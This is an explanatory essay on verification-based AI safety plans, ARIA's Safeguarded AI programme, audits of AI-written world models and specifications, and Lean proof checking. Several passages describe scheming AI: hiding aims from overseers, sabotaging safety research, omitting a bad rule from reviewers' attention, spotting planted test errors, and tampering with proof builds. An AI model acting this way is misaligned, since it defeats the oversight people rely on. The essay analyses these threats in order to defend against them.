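# How plans meant to avoid trusting AI still depend on it: formal verification, theory-first research and human enhancement

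## Three routes said to avoid trusting AI

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers worry most about loss of control, in which a capable system with the wrong aims acts against human interests and keeps people from correcting it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to a few sources. Developers have to specify a goal, and what they write down tends to differ from what they intended. Even if they state the goal correctly, the system may not learn it. A system that learns from human approval, for example, might find that it gets more approval by controlling the approval signal than by doing what people wanted. Both problems become more serious as systems improve, because the more intelligent side usually wins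 a conflict of interests.

In one common proposal, AI-assisted alignment, developers openly use AI to do much of the research on making later, stronger systems safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), gives the example of OpenAI's former superalignment team, which planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

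The AI helper might be bad at the job or might not want to do it. The executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, warns in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop", optimized for short-term performance. The essay also describes how ordinary training could produce an unwilling helper. If developers penalize bad behavior in training, a model might learn to behave well, or it might learn to avoid the penalty. If it slips out of control in order to cheat, and developers catch and retrain it, they also give it a reason to keep them from noticing next time. A model with ambitious long-term goals could be even harder to spot, because it has to look aligned in every evaluation to get deployed, and further training might then make it smarter without correcting its goals. Researchers call it scheming when an AI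 system deliberately pursues aims that it hides from its overseers. ARC's director guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the proposal fails almost from the start. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI would have to be smart enough to be dangerous before it could solve a problem that the best human researchers can't. They also see no source of correct answers to train it on and no way to check whether its alignment proposals would work.

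### The routes and their appeal

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to deliver an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that it never breaks a stated rule or an upper bound on the probability that it does. The guarantee depends on a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier (the procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the model). These approaches are appealing because a formal proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check with a proof checker, a small program that mechanically accepts or rejects proofs. A correct checker rejects any supposed proof of a false statement, even one written by a scheming AI.

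Some versions rely on containing the AI rather than showing that it is safe. David Dalrymple, who directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) until 2026, describes this approach in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He says the idea is to treat unsafe AI "kind of like uranium". Engineers keep it in a containment vessel and take out only artifacts, mostly software, that come with proofs that they meet some criteria.

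Theory-first research seeks a mathematical or conceptual understanding of aligned agents before anyone builds or trusts strong AI. It produces definitions, theorems and explanations. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Vanessa Kosoy describes a theory of learning agents that would eventually support formal proofs that an alignment protocol works "under clear, well-defined assumptions". Much of this work is called agent foundations. A summary in a LessWrong discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), gives the hoped-for sequence. Researchers would first understand what it means for an agent to be aligned, whatever it is made of, then find out what is impossible and what is necessary, and then design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves.

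ARC begins from trained neural networks instead. At present, the only way to find out how often a large language model will solve a certain kind of math problem is to run it and count. Nobody can work out the rate by analyzing the model's internal arithmetic. ARC wants explanations good enough for such predictions, so that researchers could foresee, for example, that a model tells the truth only while it believes it is in training. They could then use the predictions to define a better training objective. If this worked, confidence in a system would no longer depend on its behavior in tests, which a scheming system can fake. By ARC's own estimate, in *Returning to ARC*, the chance of achieving the most ambitious goals in time is about 10%.

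Human enhancement means raising human problem-solving ability, by methods that range from embryo selection to brain emulation, so that smarter people can do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares favor it for two reasons. First, they think present-day researchers are no better at telling a real alignment solution from one that merely feels right than the alchemists who thought they were learning to turn lead into gold. People a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might be able to tell the difference. Second, they say humans come "pre-aligned", meaning that the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else.

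That second reason is open to dispute. Carlsmith points out that the basic argument for expecting capable agents to seek power applies about as strongly to agents with human-like motives. People are comfortable around one another largely because society limits what any individual can do, and humans have no long record of turning down takeovers that were likely to succeed. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement concedes some of this by calling for slow enhancement, candidates who are already visibly altruistic, and institutions with well-designed incentives.

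### Who does the work

Two 2025 essays by Carlsmith provide useful terms. In *Paths and waystations*, Carlsmith sorts the thinking that could go into alignment by who supplies it. Ordinary human labor and the labor of present-day AI are available now. The labor of more advanced AI systems may become available later, as may "enhanced" human labor, which would be of much higher quality than any available today. Carlsmith distinguishes these last two by motivation. A brain emulation runs on a computer, but it counts as enhanced human labor if it preserves the person's motives, and as AI labor if it is too crude to do so.

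In the companion essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith uses the distinction to separate strategies. Some make central use of future AI labor without waiting for a human breakthrough in alignment. Others rest on the view that AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made that breakthrough. A stricter view, which Carlsmith attributes to MIRI's leadership, is that unenhanced humans can't make the breakthrough, so the world needs a long pause in AI development while it produces enhanced humans who can.

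Theory-first research and human enhancement seem to follow naturally from the human-first views, and guaranteed-safe AI seems meant to use AI labor while depending less on the AI. But a plan may use different labor along the way than it relies on at the end. Carlsmith lists brain scanning, mapping neural connections and other neuroscience among the jobs that AI could do on the way to brain emulation. Such a plan would leave alignment to enhanced humans whom AI had helped to create.

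### What proponents have written

Claims that these routes avoid AI are fairly narrow when read closely. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make one of the strongest in *Provably safe systems*, writing that people can validate safety proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them" (AGI means artificial general intelligence). This assumes that AI wrote the proofs. Their plan also has AI discover the algorithms and write the code, since verifying a single operating system kernel by hand took people "gargantuan effort". They want humans to stay in charge of the specifications, with AGI assisting. The independence they describe applies to checking the proofs and doesn't automatically extend to AGI's help with the specifications.

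Yudkowsky and Soares call for "multiple possible non-AI paths forward" and consider enhancement the most promising, but in the same piece they allow that "targeted biotech-focused AI" might speed up the biology. This is consistent with their objection, which is to AI smart enough to solve alignment. "Non-AI" therefore describes who solves the alignment problem, and AI could still help produce those solvers. MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, which Carlsmith quotes, has a similar scope. It reports that Yudkowsky and Soares believe "humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability", and that smarter humans should do it later.

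Connor Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith also quotes, come closest to a general rule against AI help. They argue that plans to improve alignment step by step with AI assistance contain an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. Anyone who accepts that has a strong reason to want the theory before using AI to help.

Other proponents say openly that they rely on AI. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss having language models write world models, and list as an advantage that "most of the work is offloaded to AI systems". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that Safeguarded AI cancelled a planned round of funding for machine-learning research because general-purpose frontier models would probably supply many of the needed capabilities anyway. Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded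 AI* (2026), moves £18 million into tools that "fleets of AI agents" can use to produce formally verified work. ARC is recruiting a head of automation to hand its own technical work to language models as fast as it can. Kosoy's proposal, by contrast, asks for money to hire a third human researcher.

### What "trusting AI" can mean

Whether a plan requires trusting AI therefore depends on which part of the work is meant and on what trust means. A person may trust an AI system's competence, expecting its work to be right when it tries. They may trust its intentions, expecting that it really is trying and has no hidden aim. Or they may trust it to act unchecked, letting its output take effect before anyone has tested it.

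A plan can avoid one of these kinds of trust and still depend on the others. Suppose a railway company wants the barrier at a level crossing to be down whenever a train is within a kilometer, and asks an AI system to write this safety rule in a formal language. The company installs nothing until an engineer has signed off, so the AI never acts without a check. But the engineer can't read the formal language, and signs because the English summary looks right. The company is still trusting the AI's competence and intentions, because the engineer would miss both an accidental mistranslation and a deliberate gap.

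The AI might also write the controller software and a proof that the software obeys the rule. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof whether the fault came from error or malice. The company therefore doesn't have to trust the AI's competence or intentions for the proof, but it has to trust both as much as before for the rule.

Carlsmith has three main objections to using AI for safety work. First, people may be unable to evaluate the work. Second, power-seeking systems may sabotage safety research while doing other jobs well. Third, any system capable and empowered enough to help might also be in a position to take over, in which case checking its written output would come too late. Weak evaluation makes sabotage easier, though evaluation can also fail without sabotage.

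### The trusted base

Every guarantee has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee itself does not check. For example, an engineer might calculate that a footbridge will carry 200 people. Even if the arithmetic is perfect, the bridge is safe only under conditions the calculation can't confirm: the steel must be as strong as labelled, the ground under the supports must hold, and no more than 200 people can be on the bridge at once.

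Formal verification is still well worth doing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also argue that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect those assumptions.

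Even a small chance that a proof's assumptions are wrong can greatly weaken its guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose someone proves that a system obeys its specification for *n* steps relative to a world model, and the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step. The proof then supports a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> that the system obeys the specification in reality. If *ε* is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%, even if the proof contains no mistakes.

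The trusted base of a verification plan includes the proof checker and the hardware it runs on, which are small enough for people to examine at length. It also includes the world model and the specification, which are larger and harder to judge. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants people to focus their attention there. Theory-first research also has a trusted base, though it is less clearly defined. A theorem about aligned agents helps only if its definition of "aligned" matches what people meant and its assumptions hold for the systems developers actually build. Enhancement depends on interventions that raise ability without warping a person's values, and Carlsmith remarks that a method that warped them would lose much of its point.

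AI can contribute on either side of this boundary. The checker rejects a bad proof within moments. A bad world model might be discovered only when a prediction fails, and a bad specification perhaps only when a system that follows it exactly does harm. A useful way to assess any of these plans is to ask, for each piece of work that AI does, what would reveal that it is wrong.

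## Finding where a verification plan uses AI

Verification plans usually come with a diagram of a few boxes, such as a world model, a specification and a verifier. AI can also enter through work the diagram leaves out. A language model might clean the data behind the world model, or write the English summary that an engineer reads before approving a formal rule. A reviewer can find these places by starting from the plan's final claim (say, "this controller will not cause a blackout") and working backwards, listing every artifact the claim relies on. An artifact is any finished piece of work, such as a dataset, a model, a rule, a program, a proof, or a translation from English into a formal language. The reviewer then asks four questions about each one.

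1. Who writes it? If an engineer lightly edits an AI system's draft, the AI system counts as the writer, because most of the remaining errors will come from the draft.
2. What checks it? The answer should name the person, program or test that would actually catch an error.
3. Is the checker independent of the writer? Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If they are two copies of the same AI model, they may miss the same 10%. A checker also loses independence when the writer chooses what the checker sees.
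4. What does an undetected error cost? A poor strategy for finding proofs wastes computing time. A missing clause in a safety rule could leave a city without power.

### Four kinds of check

The answers to the second question fall into four classes. A small program checks some artifacts, people audit others, people test a third group against outcomes through experience, and nothing checks the rest.

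Formal proofs are the main example of work that a small program can check, but the program can check only properties that someone has already stated in a formal language.

People can judge whether a formal statement means what they intended, which no proof checker can do. But they also get tired, skim long documents and trust clear prose more than they should. An audit counts only if the auditor could have noticed an error. In the level-crossing example, the engineer signed a rule written in a language they couldn't read. The company's records would show a human audit, but nothing checked the rule.

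Testing against outcomes means using the artifact and seeing whether it turns out to be right. This works well for a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, because errors show up within a day and do little harm. It is a poor way to check a claim about a once-in-a-century failure, because there may be no informative test until the disaster happens.

An artifact can belong to more than one class, depending on the error in question. For example, a program can confirm that a safety rule is grammatical, but only people can confirm that it covers the right dangers. An artifact is therefore best classified by the check that would catch its most serious error.

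### Where AI writes in guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make this kind of audit easier. For each of their three components, they rank the options for building it by how much safety each option would give if it worked. Their scale for world models has six levels.

| Level | World model | Does AI write it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | There is nothing to write |
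| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Yes |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which developers test against models made by people | Yes |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | Possibly |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | Possibly |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | There is nothing to write |

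A causal model states which quantities influence which others, and how strongly. At level 1, a neural network trained on years of recordings from a power grid might predict the grid's next state, though no one could tell why it made that prediction. At level 3, an expert could find the line in the model that relates temperature to demand and object to it. Level 5 suits claims that don't depend on the surroundings, such as the claim that a sorting program puts its input in order.

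The ranking depends more on how well a world model is checked than on who or what wrote it. The paper places readable probabilistic programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, "depending on the extent to which the resulting model is audited". The same program could therefore move up a level without any change to its text, once experts had read it properly. Because so much depends on what "fully audited" means, a plan that claims level 3 should state how many people read the model and what they were able to find.

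Even at level 4, some questions require data. The paper's example is whether a molecule is toxic to humans. A perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't answer that without facts about human cells, which people have to infer from observation. If AI extracts those facts from the scientific literature, it helps build the world model, although every physical law in the model comes with a proof.

The scale for specifications has eight levels, and AI appears on it in several roles.

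| Level | Specification | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition | Nothing |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language | An opaque AI system interprets it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Nothing |
| 4 | A logical formula that uses neural networks for some human concepts | The meaning of those concepts |
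| 5 | A formal specification made of parts, all of which people have audited | The parts themselves |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Nothing |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | The paper leaves this open |

A level 4 rule might forbid a robot to move while a person is within two meters, and use a neural network to identify people. People can read the rule's logic, but the rule works only if the network identifies people correctly. At level 5, AI writes the parts and people read all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank this above limited handwritten rules but below comprehensive ones, so they don't treat AI authorship as disqualifying.

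Auditing each part of a specification separately can miss problems in how the parts combine. Suppose one part lets a controller exceed a power line's normal limit during an emergency, and another defines an emergency as any time a line is above its normal limit. Each might pass review by itself. Together they let the controller exceed the limit at any time, because doing so creates the emergency that permits it. An auditor should therefore ask who reviewed the whole specification, and whether a program searched it for permitted behavior that nobody wanted.

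The verifier scale rates the strength of the evidence from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly systematic kinds of testing, ending with automated tools that examine a system's internal states while searching for inputs that make it fail. At level 6, the evaluation would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at level 7 it also starts with the inputs that seem most likely to cause failure. At level 8, the evaluators can stop after a limited time and know how much they have left uncovered. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof that the system can't fail within the world model counts as such a bound. Level 10 also requires that people can read and understand the proof.

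Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. They also say level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, even if AI wrote it and it is too long for any person to read.

The plan also uses AI, less obviously, to train the AI prover. The paper describes a loop in which one language model translates mathematical texts into formal statements while another tries to prove them, and developers train the two together. They accept a statement as a correct translation if the prover proves it and it is useful for proving other statements, as the original was. A proof checker guarantees that the formal statement is true, but not that it means the same as the original. A mistranslation that is slightly easier to prove could pass both tests. In pure mathematics this does little harm, since the result is still a true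 theorem. It matters more if people later use the same translator to formalize safety rules, and the paper envisages giving it specifications written in ordinary language.

The audit can find a weak point in one of the paper's own examples, which is replacing old, buggy software with new software that comes with a proof of correctness. AI reads the old code, infers what people meant it to do, and writes the replacement. A small program can check that the new code matches the inferred purpose, but because the old code is partly wrong, the AI could mistake a bug for a feature and include it in the specification. The proof would then certify that the new program preserves the bug. The paper proposes "interactive specification crafting with stakeholders", which makes conversations with stakeholders the main safeguard. Their value depends on whether the stakeholders can recognize a wrong answer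 and whether someone other than the AI chooses the questions.

The paper also suggests monitoring a system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. Monitoring tests part of the world model against outcomes, so it can catch a slow drift in demand, but it helps less when an action's first visible consequence is irreversible.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

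ARIA's £59 million programme is the largest test of these ideas described so far. Its plans changed enough between 2024 and 2026 that the audit's results differ for the two years.

The main proposal in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, *Safeguarded AI: Constructing safety by design*, is a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI agent within agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted to build it from three AI components. One would construct the world model and specifications. Another would search for proofs and produce certificates, evidence that a simple program can check. The third would train a powerful model into a controller that was easier to verify. Dalrymple called the world models the "root of trust" for certification and wrote that teams of humans must audit them. AI "copilots" would help develop the models under expert supervision.

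The thesis describes the copilots' work in more detail than most plans do. They would extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, take mathematical models from scientific papers, and propose changes to data to make it "consistent and plausible". An audit could easily miss the data cleaning. If an AI system discards a strange sensor reading as an error, experts reviewing the finished model won't see that reading, which may have been the only sign that the model was wrong. The list of artifacts should therefore include the original data and a record of every change.

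A weak point of the 2024 design was that its AI models weren't independent of one another. Dalrymple proposed copying one frontier model and training the copies for different jobs, then turning a final copy into the safeguarded system. The copy that described the world and the copy that acted in it could therefore share blind spots and, if the original model was scheming, hidden aims. The proof checker would be unaffected, because it doesn't rely on any of the copies. The people auditing the world model would have to catch any flaws the copies shared.

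The thesis aimed for levels 2 to 4 on the world-model scale and levels 6 to 9 on the verifier scale, so the lower end fell short of what Dalrymple and colleagues require for strong guarantees. Dalrymple was unsure whether conventional proofs would be feasible and planned to explore weaker certificates in parallel. Such a certificate might record the steps of a randomized calculation that would approach the right answer if it ran long enough. A program could check that each step followed the procedure, but not that the calculation had run long enough to be accurate.

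#### The change of plan

ARIA had reserved £18 million for a single non-profit organization to do the machine-learning work under strict security and governance. According to ARIA's list of funded projects, up to five teams could first spend three and a half months preparing proposals. ARIA then dropped the whole track, expecting frontier models to supply the abilities anyway. In the November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple recalled thinking that probably no team would win the main award. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop immediately, Dalrymple agreed.

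This mainly changes the audit's answer to the question of who writes. The earlier plan also began with commercial frontier models, but an organization chosen for its security and governance would have adapted them. Now the programme expects to use general-purpose models largely as their developers supply them. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train future models with ARIA's open-source tools, because passing a proof checker requires correctness in all cases and a checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. That should make the models better at writing proofs, but it would give them no comparable training in writing rules that match what people want.

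ARIA later cancelled a second planned round, which would have applied the tools to physical systems controlled by software. Nine teams had begun preparatory work on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). According to ARIA's programme page, the agency had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general chat access. It had assumed that developers might hold back high-risk models from open release, but fast progress had disproved this. The existing projects continue to their scheduled end. For one of them, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how those chains operate.

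#### What the 2026 thesis asks people to trust

Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 redirected the £18 million to tooling. By then the programme had also lost confidence that countries would soon agree to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, so it turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann wants a small group of people to steer and audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents.

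Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions. Ammann also lists as an open question how much AI can help, which "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". Although the programme doesn't plan to trust AI agents blindly, it monitors whether alignment methods keep working as models improve, and whether it can assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

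An audit that includes the human reviewers' tools shows how a programme built around proof checkers can still depend on AI. Ammann wants software that helps people state their goals, points out hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and directs them to the decisions that matter most. People can't review the output of a large fleet of agents without such help. But if AI selects what the reviewers look at, they are less independent than their sign-off would suggest. A scheming system could get a bad rule past them by leaving it off the list of things that need attention, without having to defeat the proof checker or argue for the rule.

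A simple partial remedy is for reviewers to choose some items at random and plant known errors to see whether the AI tools find them. Planted errors test competence fairly well but honesty less well, because a system that recognizes the test can report the planted errors and omit others.

Ammann also points out that someone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them, a problem that diagrams of verification tend to omit. A company could prove one version of its software correct and install another. The list should therefore include the installed software and whatever connects it to the verified version.

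#### The current projects

ARIA's list includes 22 theory projects, mostly on mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems and proving facts about them. Kosoy leads one on learning-theoretic AI safety, so the theory-first and verification routes share some people and funding as well as ideas. In 2025, ARIA opened a £14.2 million call for the underlying software and the tools through which people use it, expecting to fund three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA* (2025).

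The newest work is in cybersecurity. ARIA's cybersecurity call for proposals (2026) offered £20 million for three to six teams to build secure software with machine-checked proofs, plus a separate team to attack it. ARIA's programme page now lists eight projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

According to the call, the programme needs AI to write proofs because verification takes so much labour. Verifying seL4, an operating-system core of 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. ARIA argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", but it also warns that the specification may be incomplete, the description of possible attacks may omit real ones, and the trusted base may include assumptions that fail in use. ARIA's confidence therefore applies to finding proofs, and it adds other checks for the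 rest.

In each eight-week cycle, the builders build and verify for six weeks, the attacking team spends a week trying to break the result, and everyone uses the last week to review the findings and choose a new target. The attackers can watch the builders' work throughout, and no organization may both build and attack. Builders must also publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. In the audit's terms, ARIA has added a test against outcomes and a wider human audit to the part that a small program checks.

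The arrangement is good, but separate organizations may still use the same AI model. ARIA expects both sides to rely heavily on AI, and if they share a model, builders and attackers could overlook the same weakness. Using different models, and asking some human attackers to work without AI suggestions, would make the test more informative. The week-long attack also suits software better than a power station, because attackers can try thousands of inputs on a copy of a program but cannot safely do the same to a regional electricity supply.

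### A controller for a power grid

One application that Dalrymple considered in 2024 was balancing electricity grids, and Ammann still lists it as a possible use. Suppose the operator of an imaginary regional grid wants a neural network to adjust generators and batteries every few seconds. The safety rule is that the grid's frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz and no line may carry more than its rated load. An audit might produce the following table.

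| Artifact | Who writes it | What checks it | Is the checker independent? | Cost of an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned grid records | AI | Nothing, apart from occasional spot checks | No | The world model starts from false data |
| World model | AI and engineers | Engineers audit it; operators compare it with measurements | Partly | The proof describes a different grid |
| Specification | AI drafts, engineers edit | Engineers and the regulator audit it | Partly | The controller may do harm that no rule forbids |
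| Controller | An AI training process | The proof, relative to the model and specification | Yes | The controller breaks the rule |
| Proof | AI | A proof checker | Yes | The controller may break the rule |
| Proof checker | People | Experts read it and compare it with other checkers | Mostly | Every proof it has accepted comes into doubt |
| Installed software | Engineers and their tools | Tests confirm that it matches the verified version | Mostly | The proof concerns some other program |

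Ammann notes that an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be too hard to find. The alternative is to train a second network to act as a certificate. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If such a quantity exists, the system will settle. AI can do the hard work of finding it, while a much simpler program checks that it falls. The certificate belongs in the same row as the proof.

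Now attach some numbers, which are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance that the proof checker has accepted an invalid proof, a 3% chance that the specification omits something important, and a 5% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Assume for simplicity that the installed software matches the verified version, and count bad data as part of the world model's 5%. The chance that at least one of these things has gone wrong can't be larger than the sum of the separate chances:

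0.01% + 3% + 5% = 8.01%

This limit holds whether or not the errors are related. If they are independent, the figure is about 7.86%. If the smaller problems occur only when the world model is also wrong, it could be as low as 5%.

Replacing the proof checker with a perfect one would lower the limit from 8.01% to 8%. Reducing the chance of an error in the world model from 5% to 4% would instead lower it to 7.01%, an improvement 100 times as large. An operator with money for one more year of work should spend it on the model or the specification, even though progress on proofs is easier to measure.

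The proof is still useful because it removes nearly all of the risk that the controller breaks the rule in situations the model describes correctly. Without a proof, that might be the biggest risk for a large neural network. Little of that risk remains, so improving the proof further would reduce it only slightly. If hundreds of other systems depend on the checker, it also deserves more care than its 0.01% alone would justify, because one flaw could affect them all at once.

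The 8.01% chance that the trusted base is unsound also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the proof shows that the controller has at most a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule in a given year if the trusted base is sound. The operator can then claim only that the chance of serious harm is at most about 8.1%. The true chance may be far lower, since many errors in a model never cause an accident. But the operator can't assume that errors will stay harmless, because a controller that searches hard for good performance may find ways to follow the rule while causing the harm it was meant to prevent.

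For instance, the rule covers frequency and line loads but doesn't limit how often the controller may cut off customers. A controller could obey it by disconnecting the same poor district every evening. The model could also fail if new rooftop solar panels all switch off at the same frequency but are still modeled as independent. A small dip in frequency would then become a large one, even though the proof had ruled this out for the modeled grid.

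The percentages are also based on the assumption that errors are accidental. An operator might estimate the 3% by reviewing past AI drafts and counting how often engineers later found a serious omission. That is reasonable if the AI system makes honest mistakes. But a scheming system could write sound specifications for years and leave a gap in the one that matters, so its past record would be weak evidence about the next draft. The formula for adding the percentages would still be valid, but nobody would have a good basis for the 3%.

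A backup controller can limit the damage when monitoring shows that the grid no longer behaves as the model predicts. It might run the grid less efficiently but rely on fewer assumptions. It also needs its own rows in the table, because someone has to write its rules and decide which readings trigger the switch to it. If the AI system that built the main model also chose those triggers, the model and the triggers could leave out the same behavior of the solar panels, and the backup would never take over.

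## Checking proofs that AI wrote

The operator in the power-grid audit had little reason to worry about the proof, even though AI wrote it alone, because a proof assistant could check it. A proof assistant is a program that provides a formal language for definitions, theorems and proofs, and checks what people or AI systems write in it. Lean, which dates from 2013, was used for the largest AI-written proofs of 2026. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

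### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean treats a proof as an object that has to fit its statement, much as a value in a programming language has to fit its type. For example, Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, defines a number *n* as even if there is some *r* with *n* = *r* + *r*. A proof that 4 is even therefore consists of a number *r* and evidence that 4 equals *r* + *r*. If the author offers 2 as *r*, the checker computes 2 + 2, gets 4 and accepts the proof. It would reject 3, because 3 + 3 is 6.

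Implications work in a similar way. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Someone who has that function and a proof of P can apply one to the other, and the checker confirms that the two fit together. Long proofs consist of enormous numbers of such steps, far too many to write out by hand, so the work goes in stages:

1. The author states the theorem in Lean.
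2. The author writes a script of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases". Each tactic is a small program that looks for the steps it needs.
3. Lean runs the tactics and assembles the results into a proof term, a single expression that contains every step.
4. The kernel, a small part of Lean, goes through the term and tests each step against a fixed list of rules. If every step passes, Lean records the theorem and later proofs can use it.

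An author can use almost any method at stage 2, including guessing. If a tactic has a bug, or an AI system cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the script produces no valid term and the theorem fails to check. The kernel's result depends only on the term, the statement, and the definitions and axioms they refer to, not on the script or the author's reasons for it.

People want a kernel to be sound: for every term *t* and every statement *S*, if the kernel accepts *t* as a proof of *S*, then *S* follows from the axioms. This must hold whether *t* comes from a careless student, a random number generator or a scheming AI. Similarly, if a stranger gives you two supposed factors of a large number, you can check them by multiplying, whatever the stranger's motives. But a stranger with several valid answers can still choose which one to give you. Human referees are less reliable because they skim the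 routine parts and give more credit to authors they respect, so a persuasive author can get a mistake past them.

Proof assistants guard against accepting invalid proofs in two main ways. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares them. In the LCF design, the programming language allows only the kernel's own functions to create theorems, so the assistant doesn't need to keep a record of the steps. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the assistant produces a complete proof that a separate, simple program can check. Lean offers the second protection, and its chief architect stresses in the slides *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that users can export proofs and check them independently. This matters a great deal if nobody trusts the proof's author, because a checker can examine the exported proof separately from the author's code.

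### What still has to be trusted

Paulson's essay also considers a dishonest author, such as a contractor who cuts corners in verifying an operating system and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. Paulson thought it a bit paranoid to build a proof assistant to withstand this, but Lean's developers now plan for it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a guide in the Lean Language Reference, separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

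| What has to be right | How it can go wrong | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A lemma contains an unproved placeholder | A list of every axiom the theorem depends on |
| Axioms | The author assumes something false, or assumes the conclusion | The same list, compared with Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compiled calculations | The compiler gives a wrong answer that the kernel accepts | The same list, which shows when a proof relies on the compiler |
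| The build | The author's code tampers with Lean while it runs | A sandbox, and a second check outside it |
| The kernel | A bug lets a false theorem through | Other kernels, written separately |
| The kernel's compiler and hardware | The machine doesn't execute the kernel correctly | Repeat runs on different machines |
| The logic | The axioms contradict one another | Long study by logicians; no program can settle it |
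| The statement | The theorem isn't the one people wanted | People read it, and a program confirms that nobody has swapped it |

Lean's placeholder keyword, "sorry", lets an author leave a gap in a proof and keep working. Lean puts a pair of blue check marks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if an earlier lemma still has a gap, so a quick reader might miss the gap. A single command lists every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through its lemmas, and any gap shows up in that list.

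A clean list contains at most three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets an author pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third makes equivalent objects equal once they have been grouped together. Authors can declare more axioms, and one who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could then prove it in one line. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat, wouldn't ban all extra axioms, since a proof might need to assume one important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thinks each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

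Compiled calculations are a less obvious risk. Some proofs involve so much arithmetic that the kernel would take too long to check them, so Lean lets an author run the calculation as ordinary compiled code and have the kernel accept the result without checking it. The trusted base then includes the compiler and every hand-optimized routine the calculation uses. External checkers can't check these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler. It is sensible to reject all such proofs from an untrusted author.

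A hostile AI would have the most freedom to act during the build. Tactics are programs that can do anything on the computer that runs them, so a person who opens an AI's proof file to check it is already running the AI's code. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the AI's proof inside a sandbox and exports it as plain data. It then replays the proof through the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, users can also list the axioms they permit and add a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust.

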